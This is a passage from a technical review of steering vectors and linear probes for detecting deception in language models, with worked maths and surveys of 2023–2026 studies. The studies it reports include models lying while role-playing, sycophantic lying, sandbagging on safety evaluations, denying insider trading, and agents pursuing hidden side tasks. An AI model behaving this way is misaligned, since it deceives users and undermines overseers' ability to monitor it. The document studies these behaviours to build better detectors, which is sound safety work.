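A random perturbation would probably pass this test even in a model with no null space. Let $g$ be the direction in which a trait's score rises fastest. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with $g$. If the steering vector's similarity to $g$ is 0.5, a random vector of the same length changes the trait by only about 3% as much. The experiments therefore show that most directions have little effect on any one trait, which is much weaker than showing that the model ignores them.

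The latest version contains evidence against the stronger claim. On Qwen, the perturbation moved the scores for next tokens about as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the perturbation changes many tokens' scores without pushing the trait in a consistent direction, as steering does. They may well be right, but changing the scores changes the output, so those perturbations were not in the null space. A better experiment would compute null-space directions from the Jacobians of some prompts, add them on other prompts, and compare the full output distributions.

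### What would make the direction unique

Even if the null space is large, part of the steering vector is unique. For a single text, we can split any vector into $v = v_R + v_0$, where $v_0$ lies in the null space and $v_R$ is perpendicular to it. To first order, all vectors with the same effect on all the scores share the same $v_R$, which is also the shortest such vector. In the opening example, $v_R$ is $(1,0,0)$.

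Steering a behaviour requires much less than reproducing every score. Raising a trait by a set amount fixes only the number $g\cdot v$, which leaves 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions free. With $g=(1,0)$, the perpendicular vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ raise the trait equally. In a larger space, sixteen mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of 0.25 with $g$, and each would raise the trait as much as $g$ if it were four times as long. These vectors would differ in their other effects. Braun and colleagues found very different vectors that steered about equally well on average, but this doesn't show that the differences between the vectors had no effect on the model.

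Recorded activations can narrow the choice of steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two vectors as equivalent if they lead to the same outputs, even though their setting also allows a researcher to record activations. In the opening example, clean contrast pairs would give $(1,0,1)$, including the third entry, which never reaches the output. The shift-diversity theorem also uses activations, so a null space does not contradict it. However, steering experiments can't confirm the part of a vector that lies in the null space.

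An earlier version of the paper lists further assumptions that could restore uniqueness, and leaves testing them to future work. One is that the hidden factors are statistically independent, which would allow independent component analysis but requires carefully chosen contrast pairs. Another is that the factors are sparse, though assuming this could make steering less effective if they are not. Requiring a vector to work across several datasets or agree across layers might also restore uniqueness.

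### When a readable direction fails to steer

A linear probe can be highly accurate at a layer where steering has no effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a linear probe on Gemma-2-2B that was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers did not change the answer's probability.

Billa proposes a measure that needs no training. It applies the model's own last step to an activation from an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens, and checks whether the right answer gets the highest score:

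$$A_{\mathrm{lin}}(\ell) = \text{share of prompts } x \text{ for which } \arg\max_y\, u(y)\cdot \mathrm{norm}\big(h_\ell(x)\big) \text{ is correct.}$$

Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation. In five groups of tasks, including arithmetic and geography, this accuracy was zero up to layer 15 of Gemma's 26 layers and rose sharply in the last third. Steering Gemma from London towards Paris worked at layer 22, where Gemma completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same steering had no effect at layer 13.

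To compare concepts, Billa built matched sets of prompts with two possible answers each. Across 24 such concepts and five models, the highest $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ at any layer correlated with the largest rise in the target token's probability (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91). On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the target token's probability by 0.77 for continents, but typically changed it by less than 0.01 for concepts about odd and even numbers.

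Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with a peak $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on three other models. The correlation also depended on matching the prompts. Across the original five groups of tasks, which differed in format and number of answers, it was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

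Within a single concept, $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ also predicted which layers would steer well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92. Later layers tend to have both higher $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and stronger steering, and controlling for depth reduced the pooled correlation on Gemma from 0.78 to 0.51. For geography, the recommended layer had 0.1% of the best layer's effect.

Billa argues that skip connections, which add each layer's result to the activation it received, also carry the steering vector to the output. The vector's effect there depends on its dot products with the tokens' unembeddings. A vector can therefore separate two groups of texts perfectly without pointing towards the tokens the researcher wants. In one test on odd and even numbers, "odd" ranked 13,440th among the tokens the steering vector promoted.

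This account leaves out what the intervening layers do to the vector, and it suits concepts that a single token can express, such as "Paris", better than deception. Billa did get refusal steering to work at the middle layer of a small Llama model, and attributes the success to how well a direction there separated the two groups (0.988). But the early-layer failures on Gemma show that good separation does not guarantee steering, so a team would still have to test whether steering works for deception.

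### How strength changes the effect

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which each concept is a separate set of tokens and training has matched the data perfectly. For a difference of means, define

$$M(y) = \operatorname{mean}_{x\in P}\log p(y\mid x) - \operatorname{mean}_{x\in N}\log p(y\mid x),$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative texts. Because the scores are dot products, adding $\alpha v$ gives

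$$p_\alpha(y\mid x) \propto p(y\mid x)\,e^{\alpha M(y)}.$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M(y)$ exceeds the average $M$ under the steered distribution. That average rises with $\alpha$, so most tokens gain for a while and then lose. Suppose a vector for "evil" gives "deadly" an $M$ of 2, "rude" 1 and "table" 0, and these are the only possible next words:

| Strength $\alpha$ | deadly | rude | table |
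|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% |

"Rude" peaks at about 32% at a steering strength just above 2, and then "deadly" overtakes it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the target concept as a whole follows a rising S-shaped curve, and that tokens outside it peak earlier than tokens within it. They suggest looking for a middle range of strengths, where the concept is prominent but a few words do not yet dominate.

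They tested these predictions on 11 language models and saw individual tokens rise and fall throughout. The S-shaped curve appeared in most cases, though punctuation sometimes took over instead of the concept. One of their 12 concepts was lying. At a very high strength, the most likely tokens for that vector included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth". These words would fit a vector for the topic of lying at least as well as one for telling lies.

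### Side effects

Changing a concept is a weaker achievement than changing it alone. The same theory predicts a general cost, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure as the rise in cross-entropy, the loss that training minimises. For small strengths it is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)} M(y)\big].$$

The change in loss has no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of the loss. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the increase in loss. On a million tokens of web text, the loss did rise in a U shape around zero strength. It levelled off at large strengths, where the output no longer depended on the prompt.

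Park and colleagues predict that steering leaves concepts other than the target unchanged. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note a slight disagreement with this prediction, which is partly a matter of definition. Probabilities add up to 1, so if "evil" words become more likely, other words must become less likely as a group. Park and colleagues' result concerns odds, such as those of French against English, which can stay fixed while both probabilities fall. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues also expect real changes in concepts whose representations overlap with the target's.

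Billa measured the side effects of steering as the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered output distributions on 50 unrelated prompts, and efficiency as the gain in the target token's probability divided by that divergence. For arithmetic on Gemma-2-2B, efficiency was 0.84 at the layer with the highest $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and 0.094 at the middle layer. Across concepts, a higher peak $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ correlated with cleaner steering, with coefficients of 0.63 to 0.65 on three models.

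Broader evidence suggests that steering's side effects can be large. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reviews earlier experiments and concludes that steering usually harms general capabilities. In one of them, by Cooper Stickland and colleagues, steering sometimes reduced the quality of answers to complex questions as much as halving pre-training compute would. *Steering off Course* tested three steering methods on up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and found no improvement in many of them and worse performance in some. Those results mainly concern reliability, since a method can fail to change the target behaviour without affecting anything else.

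None of these measures identifies which other concepts have changed. A vector that made a model both more honest and more willing to help with harmful requests might barely affect its loss on web text or its answers to 50 unrelated prompts.

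## Deception: one direction or several

A researcher has to decide what counts as deception before testing whether a vector changes only deception. Suppose a buyer asks an estate agent whether a house has termites.

| Case | Is the statement false? | Does the speaker believe it is false? | Does the speaker mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error: the agent hasn't heard about the termites and denies there are any | Yes | No | No |
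| Lie: the agent knows about the termites and denies there are any | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed lie: the agent denies there are termites, unaware that the owner has got rid of them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth: the agent knows about the termites but mentions only the new roof | No | No | Yes |
| Role-play: an actor playing the agent denies there are termites | Yes, if fiction can be false | Yes | No |

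A lie usually means a statement the speaker believes is false and makes to mislead. The statement can turn out to be true by accident, and people can also deceive without lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, defined as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome.

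Each property in the table could have its own direction in a model. If a dataset contains only lies and honest true answers, all three properties change together in every pair, so shift diversity fails and the data cannot separate the properties.

### Why labels are hard to verify

A researcher can check whether a statement is false, but the other two properties depend on the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack examples of strategic deception labeled reliably enough to test a detector.

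Strategic deception is hard to tell from habit. A dog that whines at the door makes its owner believe it needs the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining gets it into the garden. Likewise, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably giving a trained response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers have to change what the person being misled seems to know and check whether the behaviour changes too.

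Role-play causes more trouble, because many datasets get models to deceive by giving them a character to play. In one item from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. MASK counts this response as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real. When they asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers.

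A prompt can also change what a model believes. To create a lie about identity, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Getting Gemini to drop this claim was very hard, although a simple request to stop role-playing almost always made it drop its MASK characters. Smith and colleagues suspect that the prompt had changed Gemini's belief, in which case the false answer was an honest error.

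Labeling deception from a model's written reasoning avoids some of this guesswork, since the reasoning sometimes includes an explicit intention to deceive. But deception that the reasoning doesn't mention gets labeled as honest, and a probe that matches these labels may only be detecting language about deceit.

Mislabelled role-play is a confound, so it does not average out as a dataset grows. In an extreme case from *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), probes trained on a small model's lies about one topic (geography, science or history) perfectly separated lies from honest answers on the other two. But every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the type of prompt.

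### Truth directions

Early work mostly looked for a truth direction, along which the activations for true and false statements separate, and left aside intent to deceive. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied how Llama 2 models represent simple claims about cities, numbers and Spanish words.

A probe might detect how familiar a statement sounds instead of whether it is true. For statements placing cities in countries, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability the largest model gave the text. Inserting "not" changed the correlation to −0.63, because a statement like "Paris is not in France" is false but still contains a familiar pairing.

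Training on statements together with their opposites weakens this confound and improved the probes' accuracy on other datasets. Part of the gain came from examples containing "not", but adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, even on datasets with quite different content.

Marks and Tegmark then used the vectors to change the model's judgement of whether Spanish translations were correct. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means from city statements and their negations closed 85% of the gap between the model's ratings of false and true translations. The weights from logistic regression closed only 33%, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate. This fits the distinction between concept directions and reading vectors. But more variety did not always help steering. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" statements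 reduced the vector's effect from 71% to 26%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They modelled the activation as

$$h = \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $p$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both cases, while the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ reverses under negation.

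The step from false to true is therefore $2(t_G+t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G-t_P)$ for negated ones. If a probe uses $t_G+t_P$ as its reading vector, its score for a negated statement changes from false to true by

$$2\,(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P) = 2\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2-\lVert t_P\rVert^2\big).$$

The probe works on negated statements if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. If the two are equally long, it does no better than guessing, and if $t_P$ is longer, it ranks false statements above true ones.

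In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found such a change across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, $t_P$ explained more of the truth-related variance than $t_G$, and a probe trained on affirmative statements almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, the two directions explained about equal shares. In the middle layers, $t_G$ explained more, and the probe worked on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth. They also found that truth became readable in later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, and that asking the model to judge correctness changed the directions.

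Bürger and colleagues tested their detector on lies in scenarios like the termite example. It classified 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful answers with 95% accuracy (93.8% in the conference slides for *Truth is Universal*), compared with 79% for logistic regression. But every lie was false according to its scenario, so a probe for falsehood could pass this test without detecting intent to mislead. Such a probe would miss the agent who misleads by mentioning only the new roof.

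### Probes for the intention to deceive

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried to detect intent instead. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, each training pair put the same factual statement after two different prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. A logistic regression then learned to predict from the activations on the statement which prompt came before it. The training left out the statement's last five tokens, because an opening such as "The blue whale is the" doesn't reveal whether the full sentence will be true.

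This design balances falsehood exactly, because both sides of a pair contain the same statement, but the instructions differ in every pair. The training data also contain no deception by the model, since the researchers supplied the statements.

The tests were far more elaborate than the one-line facts the probe was trained on. In one, described by Smith and colleagues, the model plays a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Another test covers sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.96 in settings such as these.

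The probe also flagged some completely honest answers as deceptive, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. A probe of the same design did worse than chance when von Klinski and colleagues used the same character's prompt for both true and false answers. Mahadik and Skapars report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did not consider their probes robust enough as a defence on their own.

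To find which parts of the method matter, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the domain and structure of the facts explained 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

They infer that the probes detect intent rather than content. That may be right, but probes sensitive to incidental features of the instructions would produce the same result. The percentages also depend on how widely each ingredient varied. The instructions covered many kinds of deception, from white lies to forgery, while the training statements were all simple facts, so the 2.5% can't be used to estimate what richer examples of deception might add.

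They then compared probes on ten datasets of the model's own answers:

| Probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | – |
| Single probe with the best average on validation data | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The last row reports the highest score on each dataset among probes for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and forgery. Choosing a probe this way requires the test labels, so a team that did not know what kind of deception to expect could not do it. Taking the highest of 16 scores also favors probes that did well by chance.

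At least some of the gain seems real. The probe that Natarajan and colleagues found best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On synthetic data of a known type, the probe for that type beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases, but ranked among the top three probes in only 8.

The largest gain in AUROC, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on MASK questions about known facts. In one of these, a Boeing spokesperson, whose job is to protect the company's reputation, must answer a question about software problems with the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would help explain why its AUROC was below 0.5.

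The probes' scores fell into four groups, so the 16 types of deception did not behave like 16 separate concepts. In the most closely correlated group, which included evasion, forgery and white lies, the typical correlation was about 0.85.

### Looking for a subspace that transfers

A probe can fail in a new setting because the activations lack the relevant information or because the probe reads them along the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026) distinguished between these explanations in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means unlike the training data). They trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.706 on the Report version of the insider-trading test, 0.874 on the Confirm version, and 0.606 on sandbagging.

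Probes trained on labelled data from each test setting reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. These components contained the information needed to detect deception, so the role-play probe had learned the wrong direction.

Next, they searched for a smaller subspace. At each step they added the component that most improved AUROC on the test setting, refitting the probe on role-play data each time, and stopped when no component raised AUROC by more than 0.001. They selected 8 to 15 components, depending on the setting. AUROC rose by 0.22 on Report and 0.23 on sandbagging, bringing it close to that of probes trained directly on those settings.

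Yoo and Skapars fitted the probe's weights to the role-play data but used labels from the test setting to choose which components the probe could use. Nobody could expect to choose components so well without those labels, so these results are an upper bound. Picking 15 components out of 100 this way means trying about 1,400 probes. Yoo and Skapars scored each choice on examples that the search had not used, which guards against luck with particular examples, but the search could still favour components that track a confound present throughout the test setting. A team with labelled examples of the deception it fears could also train a probe directly on them.

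To choose components without such labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each one and rate how well it would likely transfer. A probe using the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on Report, 78% of the way from the original probe to the upper bound. On sandbagging it reached only 0.662, or 25% of the way. A probe using the components that a role-play probe weighted most heavily did no better than one using the full activations.

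The searches provide little support for a single small subspace shared by all three settings. If there were one, they should have picked mostly the same components. On the full datasets they picked 13, 7 and 14 components, and only five appeared in more than one list. Three random lists of those lengths would have three or four such components on average. However, several sets of components might work equally well, which would reduce the overlap even if the settings shared a subspace.

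Mahadik and Skapars chose their subspace without using any deception dataset. They had small Llama models play eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower. They averaged the activations over each character's answers, did the same for the default assistant, and computed the principal components of the 16 averages. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. An activation's persona coordinates are its positions along the leading components.

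Probes trained on three persona coordinates transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on raw activations. The largest gains came where transfer had been weak. Some probes did worse on new examples from their own training dataset, as expected if the coordinates leave out cues specific to that dataset. The coordinates may also be confounded, because all the deceptive answers used to derive them came from characters the model was playing.

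### Truth across domains

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well probes on Llama 3.3 70B transfer between five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others and on most of the existing deception tests, but scored only about 0.55 on two new datasets.

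One of these datasets covered sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science question because a user with impressive credentials prefers another. In the other, the model had instructions to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements in this dataset as lies because the user expected false ones.

A probe trained on all the data together did well everywhere. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even though probes trained on single datasets miss it. However, a probe can work everywhere without detecting a shared concept. Suppose that lying moves the activation by $(1,0)$ in one domain and by $(0,1)$ in another. The reading vector $(1,1)$ detects both kinds of lie, although their directions are perpendicular. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones.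 Success on a kind of lie absent from the training data would be stronger evidence of a shared concept.

The joint probe also can't be detecting truth alone, because it has to score true statements as honest under an ordinary prompt and as lies under the dishonest one. No reading vector could do this if changing a statement from false to true produced the same change in activations under both prompts. The probe may partly detect whether a statement complies with the prompt, which is the confound in the first section's example.

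Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly which probes would transfer. For a probe $w_A$ from one dataset, a probe $w_B$ from the test dataset, and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations, they computed

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}.$$

This measure, the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, explained 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The strong relationship is not very surprising, because if $w_B$ is accurate on that data, a probe with closely matching scores will be accurate too. Unlike cosine similarity, the measure stays the same when an invertible matrix transforms the activations, so it doesn't depend on angles that the model's outputs leave undetermined. But it requires a probe for the test setting, so it can't predict performance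 on an unknown kind of deception.

Several different probes can each work in every domain. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another. Repeating this gave them five perpendicular reading vectors, all with high accuracy across the domains. They also found vectors that worked in one domain but performed close to chance in the others.

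In a steering test on factual questions, most of the domain-specific vectors slightly strengthened a smaller Llama model's preference for correct answers, while a general vector slightly weakened it. The average changes in log-odds were 0.05 and −0.07, respectively. A test of factual knowledge also favours vectors derived from factual data.

How closely sycophantic lies resemble other lies also depends on the model's training. In a separate comparison, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model, but 0.62 in the version further trained as a chat assistant.

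### One direction, a subspace or several concepts

These results have three possible interpretations. A model may have a single direction for deception that is hidden by confounds in each dataset. It may instead have a small subspace in which different kinds of deception have different directions. Or "deception" may cover several concepts that have little in common inside the model.

Clean, balanced contrast pairs could distinguish these possibilities. If deception is one direction, pairs for bluffs, omissions and sycophantic lies should all give the same vector up to scale. If the kinds of deception share a subspace, their vectors should differ, but the vector for a new kind should be close to a weighted sum of the others. If they are separate concepts, much of the new vector should lie outside the space that the others span.

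In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) made part of this comparison on Llama 3.1 70B. In one setting the prompt told the model to deceive, and in the other it only supplied a motive. On the response tokens, the two settings' vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 by chance. The vectors clearly share something, but a similarity of 0.519 leaves 73% of each vector's squared length perpendicular to the other. For fabrication, the shared part might also represent falsehood rather than intent to deceive.

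A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception. A probe trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty did much worse. When trained on instructed examples, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications.

Vectors from either setting could also steer the model in the other. On spontaneous fabrications, the instructed vector made 97% of the answers honest and the spontaneous vector 86%, compared with 35% for random vectors. These steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where the fabrication vectors for the two settings had a similarity of only 0.052 at the layer Luikham reports. Their similar effects are therefore poor evidence that the two settings share a single direction. The study covers only one model, and another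 language model labeled the spontaneous deception.

Confounds could explain many of the failures to transfer, so a single deception direction remains possible. The small gain from the best universal probe is weak evidence against a single direction, because Natarajan and colleagues varied the instructions without balancing the features that came with them. A more serious problem is that the datasets label different things. Marks and Tegmark label whether a statement is false. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep falsehood equal across classes and label the instructed intent. Ying and colleagues label whether a statement defies the user's expectation when the prompt is dishonest. Unless a model represents all of these in the same way, even perfectly balanced data would give a different vector for each label.

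A shared subspace is easier to defend than a single shared direction, partly because it is a weaker claim. Any three vectors, even unrelated ones, lie in a three-dimensional subspace, so finding a subspace that covers the known datasets proves little. It also needs to cover kinds of deception that were not used to find it. Persona coordinates pass a mild version of this test, since they improved transfer between datasets that were not used to build them. However, the components chosen for insider trading and sandbagging overlap little, which is evidence against a shared subspace.

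Several partly overlapping concepts explain the results best. Probes often transfer because the concepts overlap, but they can fail when falsehood, intent and compliance don't occur together. Some kinds of deception may not have a direction of their own. Smith and colleagues expect habitual forms to rely on separate mechanisms, and they compare the hardest case to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves to reveal an attack by another. The program needs no internal feature for this tactic, because its search can find each attack from scratch. If a model deceived in the same way, there would be no deception direction to recover, even with perfectly varied contrast pairs.

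## Whether more varied training data improves deception probes

Many deception probes seem to fail because the deceptive texts they were trained on share some other feature, such as a role or a type of prompt. Training on many kinds of deception at once should help, because a feature that predicts deception in one dataset may not predict it in another. Several studies from 2026 tried this, with mixed results.

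### A dataset with 28 families

The largest test is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. It uses 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that differ in topic or format. Each label records whether the assistant's final reply contains a statement the model believes to be false. In the training data, something earlier in the transcript almost always determines the label, so the same labels work for any competent model. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

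Nineteen of the families, containing 76% of the transcripts, come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added. After the assistant answers honestly or dishonestly, the user asks whether the answer was accurate, and the assistant replies yes or no.

| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Is the reply a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | No |
| Honest | No | Yes |
| Dishonest | Yes | Yes |
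| Dishonest | No | No |

If the four kinds are equally common, neither the honesty of the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label by itself, and no weighted sum of the two separates the lies from the honest replies. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model's activations already encode whether the reply matches the facts.

Five more families contain lies that language models wrote, for example in deception games or under pressure from a prompt. The researchers added text from other sources to these families so that a probe could not use authorship as a clue. The last four families cover special cases, such as an assistant misreporting what a tool returned. Honest and deceptive transcripts are equally common, and no family has more than 8,000 transcripts. The researchers also controlled for length and number of messages.

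They trained four kinds of probe. The linear ensemble averages linear probes from several layers, and the MLP ensemble does the same with small neural networks. The covariance probe (EFC) uses the mean and covariance of the activations across tokens, and the axial probe is a small transformer that reads across both tokens and layers. The main test was to detect when an AI agent was pursuing a hidden task alongside its assigned work in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and computing tasks. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987.

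### More transcripts from the same families

AUROC rose with the size of the training set and was still rising at the full 152,980 transcripts. The table shows the gain in AUROC on three large open models from the last step, which increased the training set from 39,000 transcripts to the full set.

| Probe | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
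| MLP ensemble | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
| Covariance | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |
| Axial | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.004 |

Nine of the 12 gains have a 95% interval that excludes zero, but most are very small given almost four times as much data. The exception is the gain of 0.175 on Kimi K3, but the researchers drew only one random sample of 39,000 rows for that model, so the figure may reflect one bad training run.

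Every training set in this experiment contained all 28 families, so the experiment measures the value of adding more data from those families. It doesn't test whether adding new families would help.

### More families with the same number of transcripts

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues ran a further experiment on Qwen3.5-397B to separate the effect of more families from the effect of more rows. They fixed the total number of rows, put the families in a random order, and took equal numbers of rows from the first few. They compared 1, 3, 7, 14 and 28 families at 3,000 and 6,000 rows, but only 14 and 28 at 39,000 rows, because even the largest family has just 7,522 usable rows. They also tested 15,000 rows. They repeated everything for ten random orders, which gave 640 probes.

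| Rows | Effect of using more families |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | Too much variation between orders to tell |
| 6,000 | 15 clear gains, nine of them over a single family |
| 15,000 | Mean AUROC changed by at most 0.015 |
| 39,000 | Mean AUROC changed by at most 0.005 |

At 6,000 rows, the clear gains over a single family ranged from 0.016 to 0.049 for the linear and MLP ensembles and were 0.038 for the axial probe. The researchers list none for the covariance probe. Across all sizes, 16 of 108 comparisons showed a clear gain from more families. Chance would produce about three, so variety seems to help a little when data are scarce. The only clear loss was 0.003, for the MLP ensemble at 39,000 rows.

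At the largest sizes, the amount of data and its variety have similar effects. On the same model, nearly quadrupling the rows raised the score by between 0.003 and 0.010, while doubling the families changed it by up to 0.005. These changes are small partly because the scores are close to the maximum. For a probe at 0.987, a gain of 0.005 would remove more than a third of the remaining error.

### What the flat result could mean

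The split into bias and noise from the section on contrast pairs helps here. Suppose that each family adds its own bias to a difference of means. Part of that bias, $c$, is the same in every family, and the rest differs between families, averages to zero and has mean squared length $s^2$. With $k$ families and $n$ pairs in total, the expected squared error is

$$\lVert c\rVert^2 + \frac{s^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

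In this formula, adding pairs reduces only the last term, and adding families reduces only the middle term. Reducing $c$ requires changing what the families contain.

Take the earlier numbers, a bias of length 0.6 and noise of length 10 per pair, with 20,000 pairs. The estimate then has the following cosine similarity to the true direction:

| Families | Bias differs between families | Bias is the same in every family |
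|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 14 | 0.985 | 0.86 |
| 28 | 0.991 | 0.86 |

This is only an illustration, because the study's probes are trained classifiers, but it shows how little the comparison at 39,000 rows can reveal. Even if all of the bias differs between families, going from 14 families to 28 barely matters, because averaging over 14 already removes most of it. The useful comparison would be between one family and many, with plenty of data for both, but no single family is large enough.

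We would also expect a flat result if all the families share a confound. One possible confound is that, because of how the researchers built the dataset, most of the lies contradict something earlier in the transcript. A probe could therefore learn to detect contradiction instead of lying. That shortcut would also work on the agents, because the transcript includes the actions they later deny. But it would not explain the same study's results on models that deny a hidden goal, because the transcript alone doesn't reveal that lie.

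Alternatively, one family may already contain most of the variety that matters. In the follow-up families, honest and dishonest first answers each occur with both true and false replies, which is the kind of independent variation the theory requires. Adding another family with the same design would change the topic but remove few additional correlations.

Probes may also need little variety in their training data to do well on this test. The researchers scored the agents by adding a follow-up question, such as whether they had done anything the user didn't ask for, and at least 19 of the 28 training families have this format. A randomly chosen family has it at least 68% of the time, and a random set of three includes such a family at least 97% of the time. This would explain why most of the clear gains at 6,000 rows were over a single family.

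The last two explanations seem the most likely, and both could be true. A harmful confound shared by all the families would probably have kept the probes' scores well below 0.987, unless the test shared it too.

### Why the number of families is the wrong measure

Environment diversity depends on which combinations of concepts the datasets select for, which a count of families does not measure. In the worked example with false statements, harmful content and role-play, five datasets were enough to isolate all three concepts. Twenty-eight families in which every lie is also role-play would not separate lying from role-play, however varied their topics.

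The nearest equivalents in FIBS to the theorem's datasets are the honest and deceptive halves of each family, which makes 56 datasets. A whole family doesn't select for deception because it contains both halves. If all 28 deceptive halves also selected for role-play, the theorem's condition would fail for the 56 datasets, as it would for only two. But one family with all four combinations of two features can be enough to tell those features apart.

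How much another kind of data adds also depends on the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared probes for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. For all three, a probe typically needed 7 to 11 generated examples of a given kind of conversation to make half of its eventual improvement on that kind. When the training data included no examples of the kind being tested, probes still achieved 95% of the improvement for high-stakes situations, but only about two thirds for instruction-following. The concepts ranked in the same order with real conversations.

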